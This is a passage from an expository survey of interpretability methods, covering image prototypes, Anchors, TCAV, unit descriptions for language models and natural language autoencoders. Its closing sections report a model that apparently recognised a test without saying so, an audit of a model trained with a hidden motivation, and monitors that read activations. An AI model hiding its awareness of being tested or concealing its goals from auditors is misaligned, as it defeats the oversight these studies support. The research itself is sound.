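The constant $\epsilon$ is small, so the similarity $g_j$ is high when some part of the image lies very close to the prototype. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these values correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities.

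The comparisons are therefore part of the computation that produces the answer, and the network makes them for every image it classifies. A buyer could look through the ten prototypes for "robin", find a patch showing a feeder, and suspect a problem before testing any photographs. Later networks of this kind keep the same structure, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) defines them in a general form that does not specify the measure of similarity.

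ProtoPNet shows the user two image patches, but it compares two lists of activations. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that patches can be similar in appearance but not in activations, or the reverse. In their first experiment, they changed colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 255, which people can't see. ProtoPNet still named the right species, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the image.

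That experiment needed deliberate interference, but the problem Hoffmann and colleagues showed in their second could arise by accident. They saved the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as if these had come from a different source. The trained networks computed strong similarities between compressed test images and the prototypes, and the matches looked sensible. When the researchers used uncompressed versions of the test images, which look almost the same to a person, the similarities dropped sharply. The networks had learned to use traces of compression, and a user looking at two matching wings could not have known this.

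People often disagree with these networks about what looks alike, even when nobody has tampered with the images. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) showed people the prototypes that mattered most for a prediction beside the parts of the image that matched them. People judged about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar, and 43% of the matches from the best of the six networks. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), people's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of ProtoTree, which arranges its comparisons in a decision tree, and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. People who saw ProtoPNet's explanations also believed 54% of its wrong predictions.

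ProtoPNet's display can also mislead users. It draws a rectangle around the matching area, and Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the activation lay on the background but the rectangle also included the subject. They outlined the most active area instead. Even a clear patch may not be informative. In a user study in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were fully useful for identifying the class.

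When Davoodi and colleagues showed people the ten strongest matches for a bird image, people guessed ProtoPNet's answer correctly 96% of the time. However, each match came with its strength and a number identifying its class, so people could add up the support for each class without looking at the birds. The researchers had also left out images for which ten matches were not enough to reproduce the network's answer. The result shows that people can follow the final sum, but not that they understand what the matched parts have in common.

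### Patches that are enough for a label

None of these displays states how much of an image has to stay the same for the label to hold. Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives an explicit condition. It divides a photograph $x$ into patches and looks for a small set $A$ that nearly always preserves the label:

$$P\big(c(z) = c(x) \;\big|\; z \text{ contains } A\big) \ge \tau$$

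Here $c$ is the classifier's label, $z$ is a version of the photograph in which the other patches may change, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.95. If the classifier still outputs "robin" for 96 of 100 altered versions that keep the feeder, the feeder meets the 0.95 threshold in this sample.

Anchors distinguish two cases that Shapley values cannot. If either a breast or a feeder is enough for the classifier to predict "robin", each is an anchor on its own. If the classifier requires both, only the pair is an anchor.

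Mann notes that it is often unclear how closely a new image has to match the patch, whereas a rule for a table of data, such as "income above $50,000", either applies to a new person or doesn't. A user who learns that a green tube feeder is enough can't tell whether a wooden one would be. The reliability also depends on how the program fills in the rest of the image. If it never tries snow, the 96% doesn't measure how reliable the anchor is in snowy scenes. Several anchors together can describe more of a classifier's behaviour, but Mann points out that the user then has to combine them and has more chances to misread them.

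### Changing one feature

A counterfactual pair shows a feature by changing it between two examples. The simplest pair for the robin classifier is a photograph with a feeder and a copy with the feeder painted out, each shown with the classifier's answer. Unlike a retrieved counterfactual, an edited copy can keep the pose, light and background the same.

It is hard to change only one thing in an image. As with occlusion, the score may fall only because the altered image looks unnatural. The user can check this by painting out an equally large piece of lawn in another copy. If that copy keeps its label, the unnatural look probably did not cause the fall in score.

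In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed a method that automatically chooses which parts of an image to edit. It takes two photographs that the network labels differently and looks for the smallest set of regions whose activations, when copied from one to the other, change the label. For a robin and a sparrow, it might outline each bird's breast. But the two breasts differ in colour, pattern and shape, and the outlines don't show which of these differences matters to the network.

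In the JPEG experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, the two versions of each photograph differed only in compression, so compression must have caused the change in similarity. A box could not have marked this cause, because compression affects the whole image.

A single pair shows a dependence in only one photograph. To see how common it is, the user can repeat the edit on a random sample. If removing the feeder changes the label in all 20 photographs, she can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 86% of similar ones, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. This applies only to the kind of photograph she sampled. If all 20 were of robins in gardens, she still doesn't know how the classifier labels an empty feeder.

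### Features that the user defines by example

With concept activation vectors, the user supplies the feature instead of relying on the method to find it, as the other methods do. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. It starts with a set of examples, such as 30 photographs of feeders, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the feeders.

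The next step is to test whether moving in this direction would raise the robin score. If $h$ gives the score from the layer's activations $a(x)$, the sensitivity for a photograph $x$ is

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v,$$

and the TCAV score is the share of robin photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. Because any set of images produces some vector, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They discard the concept if the average score doesn't differ significantly from 0.5.

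The TCAV score covers a whole class, but it counts only the sign of a direction's effect on each example, so it measures how consistent the effect is, not how large. For example, a direction that raises the robin score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it greatly in 80% of photographs and lowers it in the rest gets 0.8.

To check the method, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees. They measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing it without captions, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed these results. They also showed 50 people saliency maps from two of the networks. People correctly judged from the maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would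 give 50%. This favours TCAV, but the comparison is between a number and people's reading of a map, and nobody tested what people would conclude from the TCAV scores.

The user chooses photographs as examples of feeders, but the linear classifier can use anything that separates them from the random images. If most of the feeder photographs show small birds, the vector may point partly towards birds. For instance, a vector learned from pictures of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest among images of stripes, probably because executives often wear pinstriped suits. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement, and give the example of a vector for "striped" that also represents "red". They also show that a vector can depend on position, representing stripes on the right of an image instead of stripes in general.

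*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of examples matters. The researchers learned vectors for 32 concepts from each of two photograph collections. The vectors separated the examples in the collection they were learned from fairly well, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, or an angle of about 86 degrees. Two users who test "chair" on the same network with different examples could therefore be testing nearly unrelated directions.

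Users can reduce the problem by choosing contrasts carefully. For the robin classifier, one set of examples could show feeders without birds, and the other the same gardens without feeders. Nicolson and colleagues also recommend testing several layers, because vectors for the same concept may have different effects in different layers.

Naming the features doesn't necessarily help people much. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people given explanations that listed eight concepts with weights predicted a model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw examples instead. Accuracy varied widely between individuals in both groups.

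### When several images have the same region marked

Suppose that a method marks the feeder in six photographs of robins. The user can now ignore the lawns and fences. She can also rule out features that only some of the feeders have, such as a green lid. If $F_i$ is the set of features in the marked region of photograph $i$, the candidates that remain are

$$F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_6.$$

This set can still be large, for example if all six feeders have a clear tube, visible seed and a perch. In *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019), one prototype marks the wheels of both pickups and sports cars. The network is therefore probably not responding to the type of vehicle, but it could be responding to the round outline, the dark tyre or the contrast with the road.

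A patch may matter for its hue and not its shape, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a further explanation to ProtoPNet's prototypes. Other researchers show several training patches for each prototype, an approach that *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) attributes to Ma and colleagues. More patches help only if features such as hue and shape vary separately across them. A user would learn much more from red feeders, blue feeders and red flowerpots than from a hundred red feeders, provided she also sees how strongly the network responds to each.

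A reader who looks for what the marked regions share also assumes that the network responds to all of them for the same reason. If a method marks a robin's breast in three photographs and a feeder with a red lid in three others, the obvious common feature is red. The classifier may respond to any red patch near the middle of the image, or it may have learned breasts and feeders as separate cues, in which case the lid's colour is a coincidence. The method would mark the same places either way.

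## Example texts and written descriptions for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit inside the model has an activation at every token. To interpret a unit, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and highlight the words where it was active. This combines retrieved examples with marks on the relevant parts of each one. (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used a similar display for images, showing each photograph with its most active patch.) The reader still has to work out what the highlighted words have in common.

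The highlight shows where a unit was active, but not which words made it active. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at one word can depend on every word before it. For example, a unit might be active on "back" only in passages about money, and the highlight would still fall on "back". Finding out which words mattered requires feature attribution. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) used integrated gradients to explain how a small model classified film reviews. In one positive review, words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" had the highest scores. But Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the marked words plausibly influenced the answer, so the result shows only that the scores look sensible.

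### From passages to a description

A sparse autoencoder for a large language model can have millions of units, far too many for people to interpret one by one. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave the reading to other language models. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each unit is active.
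2. For one unit, choose 40 active passages of 32 tokens each, mark the active words and list their activations.
3. Ask a second language model to describe what the marked words share.
4. Give the description to a scoring model, without the original passages, and ask it which of some other passages activate the unit.

For one unit, the passages included "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". They led to a description of prepositions and verbs that denote "directional movement or change, often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". The scoring model then sorted five other fragments. It accepted one about needing to go back, one about the term "regression" and one about game species being driven somewhere, and it rejected one about a baritone and one about students.

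The description passed, but it isn't quite right. "Regression" is a noun, and so is "return" in another passage, "a return of responsibility". "Directional movement or change" would also cover a price that rose or a family that moved to Berlin, but nothing in the passages suggests that the unit responds to those. The two rejected fragments were so far from the topic that a much vaguer description would also have passed.

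### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a more serious problem with top-activating text. BERT is an older language model that can represent a whole sentence as one list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated that neuron most.

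In a collection of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia collection, they started with a date and reported an event, such as a wartime air battle or talks about a football stadium. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have confidently reached a clear interpretation that the other two contradict.

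Other neurons showed the same problem. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the neurons. So a clear pattern in the top sentences is very weak evidence that a unit has any particular meaning.

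Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so sentences about songs lie close together. The top ten sentences in any direction come from the outer edge of a collection, where several are likely to be neighbours and therefore alike. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the top sentences for the same direction come from different neighbourhoods in each. The researchers' measure of this effect was higher for directions with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 against 0.010), but since 1 would mean a perfect match, both values are too low to prove that neighbourhoods are the main cause. Annotators also contributed, with one reporting patterns in 27 of 30 sets and another in only 23 of 40.

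Another possibility is that neuron 221 does respond to all three kinds of sentence. Each interpretation would then be correct for its own collection, and its only error would be leaving out the other two kinds.

Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five bands by activation and counted how often common words occurred in each band. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, it did so in all four collections, which is still far above chance. The words that most often showed this pattern included "can", "is" and "was", which someone reading ten sentences about songs would be unlikely to look for.

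### Wider samples and new passages

The theorem about extremes applies to passages as well as images, so top passages also can't show how a unit responds over the rest of its range. Paulo and colleagues therefore compared descriptions written from top passages with descriptions written from passages across the whole range. They tested more than 500 units, each on 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its range, and 100 that didn't.

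Descriptions based on top passages were more specific. They were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weakly active ones, and their average scores were lower. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A test on strongly active passages alone would not have shown that the top-only descriptions missed more of the weakly active ones.

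*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the model that writes a unit's description up to ten top-activating passages and five from each quarter of the activation range. It tests the description on passages from separate articles, including some on which the unit is inactive but a similar unit is active. A description of "any movement" would therefore fail if the similar unit responded to movement and this one only to returns.

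A test of a neuron's description has to include text from other sources, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, because new passages from the same source don't remove the illusion by themselves. If a researcher described neuron 221 as a detector of questions about songs, the description could fit any number of new Quora questions even if it didn't fit other text.

People can accurately predict the activations of well-chosen units from written descriptions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 units from a sparse autoencoder and judged whether each unit would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, they judged an active unit to be inactive, which suggests that some descriptions were too narrow. But the 30 units came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, and the study did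 not compare them with ordinary units.

Choosing units by their scores is itself risky. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same units repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where the numerator is the variance between units and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of one unit. A value of 1 means that a unit always gets the same score. The table gives results for Apertus-8B, the larger of their two models.

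| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random choice of active passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

(In simulation, the scoring model predicts the activation at each token. In detection, it judges whole passages, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the right words have been marked.)

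Choosing a different random sample of passages from the same texts reordered the units' scores almost completely. For simulation and detection, the ten best units in one run overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. The averages did not show this instability; on the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

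The ICC can also be low because all units deserve nearly the same score, which leaves little real difference to measure. That would reflect less badly on the descriptions, but a researcher still couldn't rely on one run to find the best-described units. Agreement with people doesn't guarantee stable scores either. Of the scoring methods that Paulo and colleagues compared with human ratings, fuzzing agreed best, with a correlation of 0.69, but here merely rewording a description changed the fuzzing scores.

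### Synthesising a text

A synthetic text could in principle show what a unit responds to without depending on a collection of existing texts. Activation maximisation is harder for text than for images because tokens, unlike pixel colours, can't be changed by small amounts. The model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. A gradient step changes the embedding, and the result almost never matches a real token. Replacing it with the nearest real token's embedding may lose the gain in activation.

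Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. A program can instead use the gradient to estimate what would happen if it replaced token $w$ with $w'$:

$$\Delta a \approx (e_{w'} - e_w) \cdot \nabla_e a$$

Here $e_w$ is the embedding of $w$ and $a$ is the unit's activation. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a word is a large change, so the program uses the estimate to shortlist candidates and then runs the model on each one.

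In an early attempt, Poerner and colleagues (2018) instead optimised a set of probabilities over words at each position and gradually pushed them towards a single choice. The resulting short phrases activated the target units more strongly than phrases found by searching a corpus. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar returned to word swaps in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024). Their program keeps several texts at once, some with higher activation and others that read more naturally, which shows the trade-off between the two.

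Rewarding natural text makes it uncertain which words the unit depends on, as with the robin's beak. A fluent sentence for the "return" unit needs a subject and perhaps a destination, whether or not the unit depends on them. The reader can at least delete or replace one word at a time and see how the activation changes.

### Training documents that influenced an answer

Influence estimates, which predict how an output would change if a training item had been missing, can retrieve documents for a language model too. TracIn, which Kancharla lists as an example-based method, follows the model through training. It adds up

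$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t)$$

over saved versions $\theta_t$ of the weights, where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training steps at that point. A document $z$ scores highly if the steps that reduced the loss on it also tended to reduce the loss on the test text.

Influential training documents seem to resemble an answer in different ways depending on the model and the question. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the smaller models, influential passages often shared only a few words with the answer, while for the largest they were more often related to it in theme. Passages also had much less influence when two related phrases came in the opposite order from the test text, even though a reader would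 find them just as relevant.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the influential documents often contained the answer when a model answered factual questions, but rarely when it solved simple mathematical problems. For the latter, many of the documents showed how to solve the same type of problem with other numbers.

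A document can therefore illustrate the method an answer uses while sharing almost no words with that answer. A reader who expects to find the answer in the document will probably dismiss it as irrelevant. The evidence that these documents caused the answers is also indirect, because nobody retrained the large models without them. Ilyas and Engstrom's very accurate estimates don't settle this, because they concern only fine-tuning.

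### What a description gives the reader

A written description works differently from all these examples because it denotes a feature and needn't have it. An English sentence can describe a unit for French text without containing a word of French. (A description of a text unit may happen to activate the unit, as a sentence about returning might, but that isn't how it informs the reader.)

A written description has a clear advantage over highlighted passages because it names the feature, while a reader of the passages has to guess whether the verbs, the topic or the sentence structure matters. But the reader must already know the concept, and the description alone gives them nothing to inspect if the name is wrong. Someone who doubts the word "return" in a description needs to go back to the passages or test the unit.

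Prediction tests like detection check whether a description fits the inputs that activate a unit, but not what the unit does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a unit in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words connected with reputation when they activated it, although the passages that activated the unit had no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, so a researcher who relied on that score might have discarded the unit as uninterpretable.

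To test descriptions of such effects, they intervene on the unit while the model writes, and ask a second model how probable the description $z$ is given the text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

If the altered text typically makes the description "words about reputation" four times as probable, $S$ is $\log 4$, about 1.4. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word endlessly, which is easy to describe but uninformative, so the researchers compare interventions of equal strength. Units from a trained sparse autoencoder scored higher than units from a random one. Units with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than units with high ones, so a poor description of what activates a unit doesn't rule out a good description of its effect.

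### Translating activations directly

Some newer tools generate text directly from activations, without using example passages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that uses two additional copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations $x$ into a paragraph of text. The other, the reconstructor, estimates $x$ from that text alone. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph in the middle instead of a list of numbers. Unlike a description of a unit, the paragraph concerns the model's internal state at one token of one text.

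Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which forces the text to carry information about the activations but doesn't force every sentence to be true. The two copies train together and could come to rely on wording that helps the reconstructor but misleads a person. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful or interpretable text, although the explanations became more informative during training. Some explanations contain made-up details, including one that mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text the model had read.

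People can catch that kind of error by reading the original text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. When researchers tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the explanations showed signs that Claude had recognised a test, though its output never mentioned one. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations, so the verbaliser doesn't produce such remarks everywhere. It could still be responding to how artificial the test looks rather than to something that affected what Claude did.

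The reconstructor could be used to test whether a concept named in an explanation affects what the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, an explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the rhyme. A researcher could change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, use the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, add the difference to the model's own activations and see whether the rhyme changes.

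Anthropic also tested natural language autoencoders on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation, which caused dozens of odd behaviors. Auditors had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. Most audits failed, but auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

Other tools produce less text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes single units of a sparse autoencoder from their internal representation. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers by averaging Jacobians, which record how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for a version that discards the noisiest groups of positions and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's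 reasoning.

Researchers are also debating again whether they need sparse autoencoders at all. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, which he had helped to study. He blames the network's design and weak tools, and reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He thinks people can now understand most neurons in language models too, but Paulo and colleagues had found that neurons scored much worse than autoencoder units. Better tools might explain the difference, but given the BERT results, a convincing comparison should include random directions and several datasets.

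Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. In May 2026, Anthropic considered natural language autoencoders impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training, because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they read.
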